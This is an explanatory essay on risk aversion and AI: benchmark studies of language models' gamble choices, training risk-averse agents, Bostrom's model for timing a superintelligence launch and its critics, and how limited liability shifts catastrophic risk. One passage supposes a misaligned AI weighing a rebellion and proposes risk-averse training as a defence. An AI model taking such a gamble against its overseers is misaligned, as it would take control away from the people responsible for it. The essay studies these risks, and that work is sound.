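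Copies of a model can make the same choice without their outcomes being correlated. A million cars that follow one rule at a million separate junctions may still crash independently. Outcomes are correlated when they share a cause, for example if all the copies buy the same shares or misread the same road marking. A shared error about the odds is especially dangerous. Suppose a model accepts a bet that wins $200 on heads and loses $100 on tails because it thinks the coin is fair. If the coin lands heads only 30% of the time, each toss loses $10 on average, and more users only make an overall loss more certain. People share mistakes too, but a million people deciding separately would probably not all misjudge the coin in the same way.

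Using models from different companies may do little to diversify attitudes to risk. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 Americans choices between pairs of gambles. The leading models fell into two groups, conversational models and "reasoning" models trained to work through mathematical problems. Within each group, any two models' choices had a correlation above 0.8, even when the models came from competing companies. This correlation measures how similarly the models chose across questions, so it can't be used as c in the formula, which concerns outcomes.

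### How cautious are current models?

Many recent models choose gambles much as a calculator would. Ge and colleagues compared them with an imaginary agent that always takes the higher average payoff. The leading reasoning models' choices had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with this agent's, the leading conversational models' were below 0.5, and people's were only 0.14. (The researchers think the human figure is so low because they picked gambles on which people tend to depart from the average.)

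*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) estimated how heavily nine models weigh losses relative to gains. The estimates ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with about 2 for people. Refusing the single toss that Samuelson offered his colleague requires a weight above 2, so these models would generally accept it.

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, estimated the guaranteed number of tokens that AI models value as much as a 50-50 chance of 20 tokens or nothing (the gamble's certainty equivalent). On their scale of whole-token offers, a risk-neutral model scores about 9.5. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 7.57, GPT-5.1 scored 9.29 and GPT-5.6 scored 9.49. Newer models also gave almost the same answer across repeated runs. The estimate's standard deviation was 0.03 tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.002 for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, though it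 was 0.31 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The researchers suspect that newer models are steadier because they compare the gamble's average payoff with the guaranteed amount and pick the larger, which gives the same answer however the question is phrased.

A model that is risk-neutral over tokens may not be risk-neutral over large sums. When the average payoff rose from $10 to $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol's risk premium rose from roughly zero to 8% of the average payoff, and Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 10% to 24%. Two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to risk-neutral throughout. Testing an agent only on small bets could therefore mislead someone deciding whether to trust it with retirement savings.

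Some models take account of whose money it is. Mikaelson and colleagues asked nine models to choose either for themselves or for a person, whose wishes they had to estimate. Five chose more cautiously for the person. The certainty equivalent fell from 9.60 to 7.76 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and from 9.10 to 7.98 for Claude Opus 5. The other four, including GPT-5.6 Sol, made no meaningful distinction, although most people are risk-averse. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025) found earlier models similarly insensitive, in that their risk preferences did not seem to depend on age and gender as people's do.

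Context can affect a model's choice more than the numbers do. In one scenario, a pension fund for teachers could choose between a moderate guaranteed return and a 50-50 chance of earning 12% or 2% a year. Claude Opus 5 tended to choose the guaranteed return. In one answer, it wrote that the teachers had not consented to the gamble and would bear the consequences, though the researchers warn that a model's stated reasons may not be what drives its choices. Claude Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of thirteen realistic scenarios, while most other models were nearly always risk-neutral.

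*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested six models and 100 people on flying a drone, sorting patients by urgency and investing money. Five of the models kept nearly the same order from cautious to bold across all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two. The models' risk attitudes covered a narrower range than people's, so handing decisions to a few models could remove much of the variety in how a population takes risks.

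These experiments mostly used hypothetical choices, and Mikaelson and colleagues tested only even odds. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about how an agent would treat a tiny chance of disaster.

### Training models to be more cautious

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues for training AI systems to be risk-averse about their own resources. A system that had harmful goals despite its training might then accept a modest, reliable payment for cooperating instead of gambling on a rebellion. In an online discussion of the paper, one of its authors was unsure that the training would still work in AI far more capable than people, but thought it worth trying as one line of defence.

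In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to make four open models, with 9 to 31 billion parameters, risk-averse. They wrote a description of a risk-averse character, including an exponential utility function with a risk tolerance of $100. They put the description in the prompt of one copy of each model and trained a second copy, without the description, to match the first copy's responses.

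They then tested the trained models on gambles in unfamiliar formats, such as decisions buried in a longer task. The best versions of the two Qwen models chose the option that fitted the target in 90% and 95% of cases, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained directly on the original test's format. For the two Gemma models, direct training worked as well or better. General ability hardly changed, but all four models came to prefer immediate rewards more strongly, and the larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question close to the point of indifference.

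Under the description, the model should be cautious only with its own resources and follow users' risk preferences when handling users' resources. Some of the caution still carried over to users' money, but more weakly. Training for safety could therefore make an agent a worse proxy for a user who wants to take more risk.

Dhoot and colleagues point out that an agent with copies may drift towards risk neutrality if it treats its own choice as evidence of what they will do, because it then sees itself as choosing for a long series of gambles. Applying an exponential utility function to the copies' combined winnings would prevent this, since by Samuelson's theorem an agent that always refuses one toss must also refuse a million. But with a risk tolerance of $100, the agent would turn down a million tosses with an average total gain of $50 million, even if the tosses were independent and there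 was practically no chance of an overall loss.

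## Losses that everyone suffers at once

Risk spreading works because each person's share of a loss shrinks as more people join the group. But some losses can't be divided among people. If a chemical plant pollutes a town's air, every resident breathes it, and they don't breathe any less of it when more people move in. Economists call such harms non-rival, because one person's exposure doesn't reduce anyone else's.

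### When each person bears the whole loss

Suppose the plant has a 10% chance of an accident that would do $20,000 worth of damage to each resident, and everyone has a risk tolerance of $100,000. The average loss is $2,000 per person, and the risk premium is another $190. When a group splits a loss, the total premium shrinks as the group grows, but in the polluted town each resident bears the full variance v. If each of the n residents has a risk tolerance of t, their premiums add up to about nv/(2t), which grows with the population.

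| People affected | Total premium if they split one $20,000 loss | Total premium if each loses $20,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $190 | $190 |
| 1,000 | $0.18 | $190,000 |
| 1,000,000 | less than a cent | $190 million |

The economist Anthony Fisher raised this objection to the Arrow-Lind theorem in 1973, in a note on environmental externalities. He argued that a government can divide a project's costs among taxpayers, but not the dirty air it produces. It could compensate one polluted town out of national taxes, but if the pollution covers the whole country, the taxpayers and the victims are the same people.

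Uncertain benefits can be non-rival too. If a public laboratory is looking for a cure that anyone may use, each patient faces the full uncertainty about whether it will work. The total risk premium grows with the number of patients, but so does the total expected benefit, so a larger population doesn't change how attractive the project is per person.

A group of similar people should therefore be exactly as cautious about a non-rival gamble as any one of them. If the plant offered each resident $2,100 to accept the risk, that would cover the average loss of $2,000 but not the full $190 premium. The residents should refuse the offer regardless of how many of them there are.

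### Ten per cent each, or ten per cent for everyone

Death is the extreme case of a loss that each person bears in full. Suppose the 1,000 people on an island must go through one of two ordeals. In the first, each islander has an independent 10% chance of dying. In the second, a single disaster has a 10% chance of killing them all.

Suppose the 1,000 people on an island must undergo one of two ordeals. In the first, each islander has a separate 10% chance of dying. In the second, there is a 10% chance that everyone dies, and otherwise everyone survives. Both ordeals kill 100 people on average, and an islander who cares only about staying alive has no reason to prefer one to the other. But the first almost always kills between 80 and 120 people and leaves a working society, whereas the second could leave no society at all.

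The difference grows if the ordeal is repeated every year. Suppose births always increase the number of survivors by a ninth, just enough to replace a 10% loss. After 50 years of separate deaths, the island still has about 1,000 people. After 50 years of shared risk, there is a 99.5% chance that it is empty and a 0.5% chance that it has 194,000 people. The average population is 1,000 in both cases, so the average is a poor guide to what will happen to the society.

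*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) models how people value the future when they could die individually or in an extinction. Let m be a person's yearly chance of dying while humanity survives, and M the yearly chance that humanity goes extinct. A selfish person multiplies the value of next year's consumption by (1 − m)(1 − M), the chance of being alive to enjoy it. The two risks enter the formula in the same way, so only their combined effect matters to that person.

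Someone who also values their descendants' consumption multiplies by (1 − m)(1 − M)(1 + b), where b is the birth rate. If births exactly replace individual deaths, m and b cancel and only 1 − M remains. Having children can make up for ordinary deaths in a family, but not for extinction. The economist Arthur Robson reached a similar conclusion about evolution in 2001. He found that natural selection should favour gambles that each individual wins or loses separately over gambles with one shared outcome, even if each individual's odds are the same.

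The "paradox" in the title is that people who recognise a higher extinction risk have less reason to invest in preventing extinction. They become more impatient, because the future is less likely to arrive. For example, a project that cuts a constant yearly risk from 2% to 1% raises humanity's expected lifespan from 50 years to 100. If the same project cuts the risk from 11% to 10%, it raises the lifespan only from about nine years to ten. The paradox is weaker for a project that removes most of the danger at once, which might be possible when the danger comes from one technology.

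Fairness makes the two ordeals harder to compare. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed in 1980 that a preference for sharing risk equally can conflict with a preference for avoiding catastrophe. Suppose ten workers must do a dangerous job, and the foreman can either give it to one worker, who will certainly die, or divide it so that each has an independent 10% chance of dying. The average is one death either way. The second plan is fairer, but it has a 26% chance of killing two or more people, whereas the first plan can kill only one.

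Someone who always prefers equal risks must accept a more variable death toll. The chance that two independent accidents both occur is the product of their probabilities, and if those probabilities have a fixed sum, their product is largest when they are equal.

The workers could escape the conflict by drawing lots for who does the job, since each would then have a 10% chance of dying and only one would die. A lottery works only if one person's death spares the others. When a disaster kills everyone or no one, everyone has the same odds and the same outcome, so it is perfectly equal by both measures. The objection to it must therefore rest on what is lost when nobody survives.

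### A patient choosing surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated that people alive today could gain from building superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, even if it had a high chance of killing everyone. His calculation used a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. The result surprised many readers because Bostrom has argued for over two decades that humanity should take extinction risk seriously.

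Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may rationally choose an operation that could kill them because without it the disease eventually will. About 170,000 people die every day. A successful superintelligence might cure ageing, so refusing to build it could also lead to deaths.

The simplest version of the argument offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom assumes that everyone's yearly chance of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

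(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

The launch passes this test as long as x is below 97%. The limit is that high mainly because of the assumption about ageing. If success added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the limit would be one third. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life now, the limit would be two thirds.

A patient can also wait for a better surgeon. In Bostrom's second model, safety research gradually reduces the chance of disaster, but people keep dying while they wait. The best moment to launch is when the chance of disaster has fallen to

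(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate now (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the chance of disaster starts at 50% and falls by a twentieth of its current level each year, the model recommends launching after 8.8 years, when the chance is still 32%.

At that point, another year of research would lower the chance of disaster by about 1.6 percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during the year, and each of them would lose a 68% chance of a very long life. Even counting the extra year of ordinary life, these deaths cancel the gain from waiting. Waiting until the risk fell to 1% would take 76 years, and about 85% of the people alive today would be dead by then.

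Bostrom's equations give quite different answers when the assumptions change. Each row below starts with a 50% chance of disaster, which falls by 5% of its current level each year unless the row gives another rate.

| Assumption | Best wait | Risk at launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average person, 40 years left | 8.8 years | 32% |
| Risk falls by 1% a year | none | 50% |
| Risk falls by 50% a year | 3.9 years | 3% |
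| Future years discounted at 3% a year | 15.3 years | 23% |
| Discounted, but life twice as good after launch | 5.7 years | 37% |
| Person with 10 years left | none | 50% |
| Person with 60 years left | 14.7 years | 23% |

Very slow safety progress favours launching at once, because waiting reduces the danger so little. Discounting the future favours waiting, because most of the promised 1,400 years are far away, while the danger is immediate. But if life after launch would be much better as well as longer, impatient people want that life sooner.

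The old and the ill have fewer years to lose if an early launch of superintelligence goes wrong, and they are more likely to die before a later one. Bostrom concludes that giving extra weight to the worst-off, as many theories of justice do, would make the best launch date earlier. People also care about relatives of other ages, but he thinks this roughly balances out, since grandparents worry about grandchildren and children worry about parents. A cure for ageing that didn't depend on superintelligence would be a reason to wait much longer.

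Risk aversion also lowers the tolerable risk. Few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die immediately, so most people evidently don't think 80 years is twice as good as 40. Bostrom models this with a mildly curved utility function taken from health economics. Applying that curve to fixed lifespans of 40 and 1,400 years would lower the 97% limit to about 93%. Bostrom concludes that even substantial risk aversion doesn't radically change the results, but that conclusion depends on how steeply the value of extra years falls. If someone thinks 1,400 years is only twice as good as 40, their limit is 50%.

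In his more detailed models, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once the dangerous system exists, because researchers can then test it directly. In many of these models, the best plan is to reach that stage quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. When tests can reveal how dangerous the system is, the best plan is a rule for deciding when to launch based on the results, rather than a fixed date.

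He does not present 97% as an acceptable risk. In an online discussion of the paper, he said the simple model only shows when launching would raise life expectancy, and that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. The paper says its analysis does not by itself imply any policy, partly because a badly designed pause could do harm.

### What the patient's calculation leaves out

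One critic in that discussion started from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the chance of disaster can also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. Suppose someone offers to kill 97% of humanity for certain and give the other 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years. In the simple model, this is worth exactly as much as a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone gets that life expectancy. Most people would find the first offer monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the second is worse in one respect, because it would probably leave no one to have descendants.

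Bostrom replied that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to continue, and that the first offer produces extremely unequal outcomes. Both points are reasonable, but equality favours the gamble in which everyone shares the same fate, as it did on the island, so the point about inequality can't resolve the worry about extinction.

The weight given to future people can be added to the simple model. Suppose that humanity would otherwise survive, and that someone values its survival as much as F extra years of their own life. Launching is then worthwhile if (1 − x)(1,400 + F) exceeds 40 + F. When F is 40, the limit falls only from 97% to 94%. When F is 1,400, it is 49%, and when F is 140,000, it is about 1%. A slight concern for posterity therefore changes little, while a strong concern overturns the result. (If superintelligence would also protect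 humanity from other dangers, the limits would be higher.)

Commenters disagreed about how much people care about posterity. Some pointed to falling birth rates and weak climate policy as evidence that most people care mainly about the living. Others replied that governments plan for nuclear waste centuries ahead, and that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to whether there are any. This last point seems right, but it doesn't determine what F should be.

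The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the model misrepresents what living people want. In *Full speed ahead!*, he guesses that most ordinary people would refuse to accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. Patients do accept dangerous operations when they expect to die without them, which counts against his guess. But he is surely right that many people want things that a count of life-years omits, such as a world that continues after them.

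He also accuses Bostrom of setting up a "motte-and-bailey", in which a writer makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when criticised. Here the bold claim is that humanity should move fast, and the modest one is that a particular set of assumptions would favour doing so. Bostrom openly states the restriction to existing people in the paper's subtitle. However, the surgery analogy, which treats humanity as a single patient who can consent, is easier to remember than the restriction.

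Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, describes a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks the passengers first. Häggström accepts that giving every person on Earth a veto would effectively ban advanced AI, but he thinks its developers should need the consent of a solid majority.

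Häggström also discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept in return for continued AI development. Aaronson puts his own at 2%, partly because AI might protect humanity from other threats. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried a separate 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

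Other critics objected that the model allows only two outcomes, a quick death or a long and healthy life. An AI that served a few powerful people could leave everyone else alive but in permanent servitude, which might be worse than dying. Another commenter complained that Bostrom treats medical progress without superintelligence as a side case, although it is an obvious alternative for saving the same lives. Both omissions make an early launch look better than it should.

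### Trading growth against survival

Economists have asked a related question about wealth. Charles Jones (2024), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considered how long a planner concerned with everyone's welfare should run an AI that speeds up economic growth but has a constant yearly chance of causing extinction. In a simple form of the problem, the planner maximises the chance of survival multiplied by the utility of the consumption that people reach. The AI should keep running as long as

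growth rate ÷ yearly extinction risk > value of a year of life

with the value of life measured in years of consumption.

For example, suppose the AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, so the left side is 10. Suppose also that a year of life is initially worth six years of consumption, so the right side starts at 6. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so the right side rises. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, the right side reaches 10 after 40 years. The planner should stop then, when the total chance of extinction has reached 33%. If the value of extra consumption falls faster, with a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2 instead of 1, the planner should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%.

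If AI also reduces ordinary mortality, the planner should tolerate a much higher total risk, as Bostrom notes in summarising Jones's work. Several more decades of life might be a good reason to risk one's life, even though more consumer goods would be a poor reason for people who already have plenty.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also use an imaginary planner who acts for humanity's welfare. They consider AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people and that takes over the main decisions in the economy. If its goals match human welfare, growth rises from 1.75% a year to 30%. If they don't, everyone dies at once. With a discount rate of 3%, the highest chance of extinction that the planner should accept is:

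| Coefficient of relative risk aversion | Highest acceptable chance of extinction |
| --- | --- |
| 0.7 | anything below 100% |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

The highest acceptable risk falls sharply when risk aversion is above 1, because the value of people's lives then has an upper limit, however rich they become. In this model, people today are already close to that limit. When risk aversion is 0.7, the value of the successful future is infinite, so any chance of reaching it justifies the gamble. Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5, which is in line with most estimates of how people treat money, and conclude that the planner should refuse the gamble unless the AI is almost completely safe.

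The 0.28% limit also depends heavily on how far consumption is assumed to exceed the minimum needed to survive. The model's published results fit a ratio of about 47,000, which would mean that someone who spends $47,000 a year needs only $1 a year to stay alive. At a coefficient of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption. If it were worth six, as in the example for Jones's problem, the same formula would give a limit of about 16%. Diminishing returns to wealth are still a reason for caution, but the exact limit is not very reliable.

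The estimates of what safety is worth are less sensitive to the ceiling, because they use a coefficient of 1, which has no ceiling. The planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This is measured against the enormous wealth that safe AI would bring, so it isn't a proposal to tax people that heavily now. Even if the risk were a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance 50 years later, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption a year to remove it. Spending on AI safety is close to zero as a share of the world economy, so the model supports spending far more even if its exact figures are wrong.

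Growiec and Prettner warn that their assumptions about attitudes to risk come from studies of individuals, and that nobody knows how well these describe humanity's attitude to extinction. They think individuals may be more willing to risk their own deaths than humanity should be to risk its own extinction, because new generations replace the people who die.

### Mortal people and a society that could last

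To see how large this difference is, suppose a society faces the same choice as Bostrom's patient. Superintelligence again starts with a 50% chance of killing everyone, and research reduces this risk by 5% of its current level each year. But the society's planner cares only about whether humanity survives in the long run. Apart from AI, humanity has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of destroying itself, and a successful launch would remove that danger.

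Bostrom mentions a model of this kind by Binder (2021), in which the planner should wait as long as another year would raise the chance of a safe launch by more than that year's background risk. With these numbers, the planner should wait 64 years and launch when the chance of disaster is 2%. The average living person, facing the same AI and the same rate of safety progress, would do best to launch after nine years, when the chance of disaster is 32%.

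The two answers differ because a person with 40 years left has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, 25 times the risk this society faces. Waiting for a safe launch therefore makes sense for the society but not for the person. If the society's yearly background risk were 1%, it should launch after 22 years, at a 16% chance of disaster. So people who expect a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic soon have a reason to favour a faster launch.

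Every member of a society could therefore approve a launch that the society ought to postpone, without being reckless or mistaken about the odds, if each voted only on their own life expectancy. This also means that a leader's willingness to bear the same risk as everyone else is weak reassurance, particularly if the leader is old or ill and has little to gain from waiting. The opposite was true of the small financial gamble split among taxpayers, where the group had good reason to take more risk than its members would.

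## Companies: limited liability, shareholders and managers

The shareholders of a large company are much like taxpayers splitting a small financial gamble. Most own a tiny part of the company and have other savings, so they have good reason to want it to take financial risks that none of them would take alone.

Smith calculates how much risk shareholders should want a company to take. Suppose an investor with a risk tolerance of $100,000 owns $10,000 worth of shares in a $10 billion company. The investor owns one millionth of the company, so if it loses $2 billion, the investor loses $2,000. The investor would therefore want the company to act as if its risk tolerance were a million times their own, or $100 billion, which is ten times the company's value.

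The ratio of ten doesn't depend on the company's size. An investor whose risk tolerance is a fraction p of their wealth, and who keeps a fraction f of that wealth in the company, wants the company to have a risk tolerance of p/f times its value. The investor in the example has $600,000, so p is 1/6 and f is 1/60. People differ a lot in p, but Smith concludes that if shareholders have no more than 5% of their wealth in a company, the company's risk tolerance should be at least as large as its value.

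### Managers with everything in one company

The company's executives are usually much less diversified. A manager whose savings are all in its shares, and whose career would suffer if it failed, has an f close to 1. With the same p of 1/6, that manager would want the company's risk tolerance to be only a sixth of its value. Howard typically found a figure close to this when he interviewed top executives.

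The investor wants the company to accept a gamble with equal chances of gaining $3 billion and losing $2 billion, and the manager wants it to refuse. With the exponential utility function used earlier, the gamble has a certainty equivalent of $469 million at the investor's preferred tolerance of $100 billion, and −$926 million at the manager's preferred tolerance of $1.67 billion.

Managers legally owe shareholders a duty of loyalty, which Smith takes to mean they should set their personal stakes aside. He doesn't think most managers are being selfish, but suspects that they feel losses more keenly than gains and judge each project alone, and that company appraisals encourage both habits. A division head whose bonus depends on one project has the same reason to refuse it as Samuelson's lunch colleague had to refuse one coin toss, even if the company makes a hundred such bets a year.

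Some caution serves shareholders, because bankruptcy and raising outside money after a large loss are both expensive. Bickel (2006), in *Some Determinants of Corporate Risk Aversion*, estimated that these costs, together with conflicts of interest between managers and shareholders, could not fully explain the caution that other researchers had reported.

Like the Arrow-Lind theorem, Smith's argument covers only risks unrelated to people's other income. He also leaves out lenders and employees, on the grounds that contracts and the law protect them.

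### Gambling with lenders' money

Limited liability means that the owners of a company can lose no more than they invested. If the company owes more than it has, some of its creditors aren't paid in full. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) points out that this rule moves risk from shareholders to creditors but doesn't remove any.

One explanation for limited liability is that it saves shareholders work. If every owner of a General Motors share were liable for the company's debts, each would have to keep track of those debts and of how much the other shareholders could pay. It is probably easier for the company to pay its lenders a little more interest for bearing the risk.

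Limited liability gives the owners of an indebted company a reason to gamble. Jensen and Meckling note that nobody would lend $100 million to a business whose owner had put in only $10,000. The owner would favour projects with a small chance of a very large payoff, because he would keep most of the gains and the lenders would bear most of the losses.

For example, a company that owes $100 million might choose between a safe project that pays $110 million and a risky one with a 10% chance of paying $600 million and a 90% chance of paying nothing.

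| Project | Average total payoff | Average to lenders | Average to owner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | $110 million | $100 million | $10 million |
| Risky | $60 million | $10 million | $50 million |

On average, choosing the risky project destroys $50 million of value, yet the owner gains $40 million because the lenders lose $90 million. Even a fairly cautious owner might prefer a 10% chance of $500 million to a certain $10 million.

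Lenders who expect the owner to choose the risky project will pay only $10 million for the company's promise to repay $100 million. The owner then raises less money because of his own bad incentives, so he benefits from reassuring lenders. He might accept restrictions on future borrowing, or pay an independent auditor to check the accounts. Jensen and Meckling doubt that such contracts could protect lenders completely, since they would have to specify nearly every management decision. Still, lenders choose whether to lend and on what terms, whereas people who live near a chemical plant have no comparable contract with its owners.

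### Harm that a company can't pay for

A company that injures people who never agreed to deal with it may be "judgment-proof", meaning that it can't pay all the damages a court might order. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell shows that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability exactly like one that creates $30,000. This person will take too little care, and may also take up activities whose total costs exceed their benefits.

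Consider a company with $10 billion of assets and a project that has a 98% chance of gaining $3 billion. There is a 2% chance that it instead causes $500 billion of harm. For society as a whole, the average result in billions of dollars is

0.98 × 3 − 0.02 × 500 = −7.06

The owners can lose only the company's $10 billion, so their average result is

0.98 × 3 − 0.02 × 10 = 2.74

Society therefore expects to lose about $7 billion, while the owners expect to gain about $2.7 billion. The difference of $9.8 billion is the average uncompensated harm to victims. Making shareholders more risk-averse would barely help. If they wanted the company to act with a risk tolerance of $100 billion, as in Smith's example, the project's risk premium would be only about $17 million.

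The owners also have little reason to make the project safer. A precaution that cut the chance of disaster from 2% to 1% would be worth about $5 billion to society but only $130 million to them, so they wouldn't pay $1 billion for it. A company with more than $147 billion to lose would reject the original project, even if its owners cared no more about the public.

An undiversified manager might reject it too. The next table gives the highest chance of disaster each party would accept for a $3 billion gain. The manager wants the company's risk tolerance to be a sixth of its value, and society is assumed to weigh only average gains and losses.

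| Party | If the harm is $500 billion | If the harm is $5 trillion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Society | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| Diversified shareholders | 22% | 22% |
| Undiversified manager | 0.2% | 0.2% |

With $500 billion at stake, the manager's fear of losing everything happens to protect the public. A board that persuaded the manager to think like a shareholder would remove that protection. But the manager would accept just as much risk if the potential harm were ten times larger, because neither the manager nor the shareholders have any financial reason to care about harm beyond the company's $10 billion.

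The legal standard also affects whether people take precautions. Under strict liability, a party pays for any harm it causes, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it failed to take proper care. Suppose Shavell's person with $30,000 could spend $400 to cut the chance of the $100,000 accident from 2% to 1%. The precaution saves society $1,000 on average, but under strict liability it saves the person only $300, so they don't take it. Under a negligence rule, they would take it, because it frees them from liability and saves them $600.

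Shavell shows that negligence rules can lead parties to take proper care even if they could not pay for all the harm they might cause. However, when a party takes proper care, victims bear any harm that remains, so too many people may engage in the dangerous activity.

Shavell also finds that potentially judgment-proof parties have less reason to buy liability insurance. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover for the $100,000 accident, 70% of the premium would cover losses they would never have had to pay. Even someone who dislikes risk may reasonably choose not to buy insurance, which is one argument for making it compulsory.

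### When bankers had more to lose

Banking offers the best historical tests of whether liability changes behaviour. Before 1933, most American banks had "double liability", which meant that the owner of a share with a face value of $100 might have to pay up to another $100 if the bank failed. Some states gave their own banks ordinary limited liability instead.

*Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021) compared about 4,200 similar-sized banks in neighbouring states during the Great Depression. Banks with limited liability had a 29% higher rate of distress than banks whose shareholders had to make extra payments if the bank failed. Distress included closures, takeovers and emergency fundraising. Shareholders made the extra payments only after a bank had failed, so the money can't have kept banks open. The extra liability probably reduced distress by changing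 how bankers behaved.

*Reducing Moral Hazard at the Expense of Market Discipline* (2018) casts some doubt on this. Anderson, Barth and Choi compared banks in New York and New Jersey and found no sign that double liability reduced risk before the Depression, at least as measured by cash and capital. During the Depression, banks with limited liability lost an extra 2.75 percentage points of deposits every six months compared with banks with double liability. The researchers think double liability reassured depositors, who then had less reason to watch their bank.

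In both studies, the banks' cash and capital looked similar before the crisis. The banks with limited liability may have made riskier loans, which wouldn't show up in those figures, or they may have gambled after their first losses. Their depositors may also have been quicker to withdraw their money. Aldunate and colleagues think the withdrawals mostly reflected the banks' poor health, but these explanations are hard to separate.

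Marriage law provides a cleaner test. In the 1860s and 1870s, bank presidents in New England typically owned a large part of their banks, under double liability. New state laws had let newly married women keep their own property, so a president who married after the change could shelter his wife's money from the bank's creditors. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2019) found that banks whose presidents had this protection borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression of 1873 to 1878, after allowing for each president's state, age and age at first marriage. The effect was stronger when the wife was richer, which is consistent with bankers responding to how much they could lose.

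The researchers also checked whether cautious bankers held back useful investment. Local factories were no less likely to adopt steam power when the presidents of nearby banks had more to lose. But liability can do harm in a crisis. *Choosing to Fail*, by Anderson, Calomiris and Rhee (2026), studied California banks around the Panic of 1893, when their shareholders had unlimited liability. Managers with more of their own money at risk were more likely to close their banks early and in an orderly way. This protected depositors but made the fall in lending worse.

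Pollution is closer to Shavell's problem, because the victims have no contract with the company. A US Supreme Court decision gave some parent companies more protection from their subsidiaries' clean-up costs. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, found that toxic emissions from the affected subsidiaries then rose by 5% to 9%. The increase seems to have come from lower spending on pollution controls, not from higher production. The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* describes a study that linked each extra layer of corporate structure to 39% more toxic emissions. This is weaker evidence that the layers cause pollution, because companies may put their dirtiest plants behind extra layers.

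The evidence suggests that people take more risk when they have less to lose. But the effects on emissions and bank failures are moderate, and none of these studies involved a possible loss fifty times a company's assets.

### Profiting from a risk to everyone

This kind of problem can arise without a company. In *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (AI Impacts, 2022), Katja Grace argues that someone can strongly dislike human extinction and still profit from making it slightly more likely. She describes a person choosing between an AI lawyer for $100 and a human lawyer for $10,000. The client believes that giving work to such systems is gradually taking power away from humanity, but one case contributes very little to that, and hiring the AI saves $9,900 immediately.

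Grace's other example is a person who must either deploy the largest AI model so far or try to cancel the project. They think that some future model will threaten humanity's existence, but that there is only a 1% chance it will be this one. Cancelling would seriously damage their career. At those odds, they should cancel only if they value humanity's future more than a hundred times as much as avoiding that damage.

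The underlying problem is an externality, a cost of a decision that falls on people who didn't make it. Imagine that a project leader would need $1,000 to accept a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying. She can earn $100,000 by launching a system with the same chance of killing everyone. If she considers only her own life, she gains $99,000. If all eight billion people would need the same $1,000, the risk costs humanity $8 trillion.

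She could care about other people and still launch. She would launch unless she valued everyone else's combined survival at least 99 times as much as her own, which means valuing each stranger's life at only about one eighty-millionth of hers. Most people would presumably say they care more than that.

Grace's argument therefore depends on whether people's concern for strangers grows with the number of strangers. She notes that people rarely give much of their wealth to poorer people who would benefit from it more, which suggests their concern doesn't grow much. She adds that many people say they don't care about humanity's long-run survival for its own sake, and that the danger may arrive decades after the decisions that caused it. A person who expects others to take the same risk anyway has even less reason to hold back.

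Individuals can be judgment-proof too. An uninsured driver with $5,000 in savings can cause a million dollars' worth of injuries. But individuals usually escape paying because they are poor, while a company's owners can stay rich even when the company can't pay. A company can also raise enough money to attempt something that could harm millions of people. Companies therefore worsen an existing externality problem.

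### Owners who would die too

This theory fits frontier developers least well when the possible disaster is extinction. Limited liability protects an investor's house and savings, but not their life. The threat of damages also wouldn't deter a reckless developer, however large its assets, because no one would be left to award or receive them.

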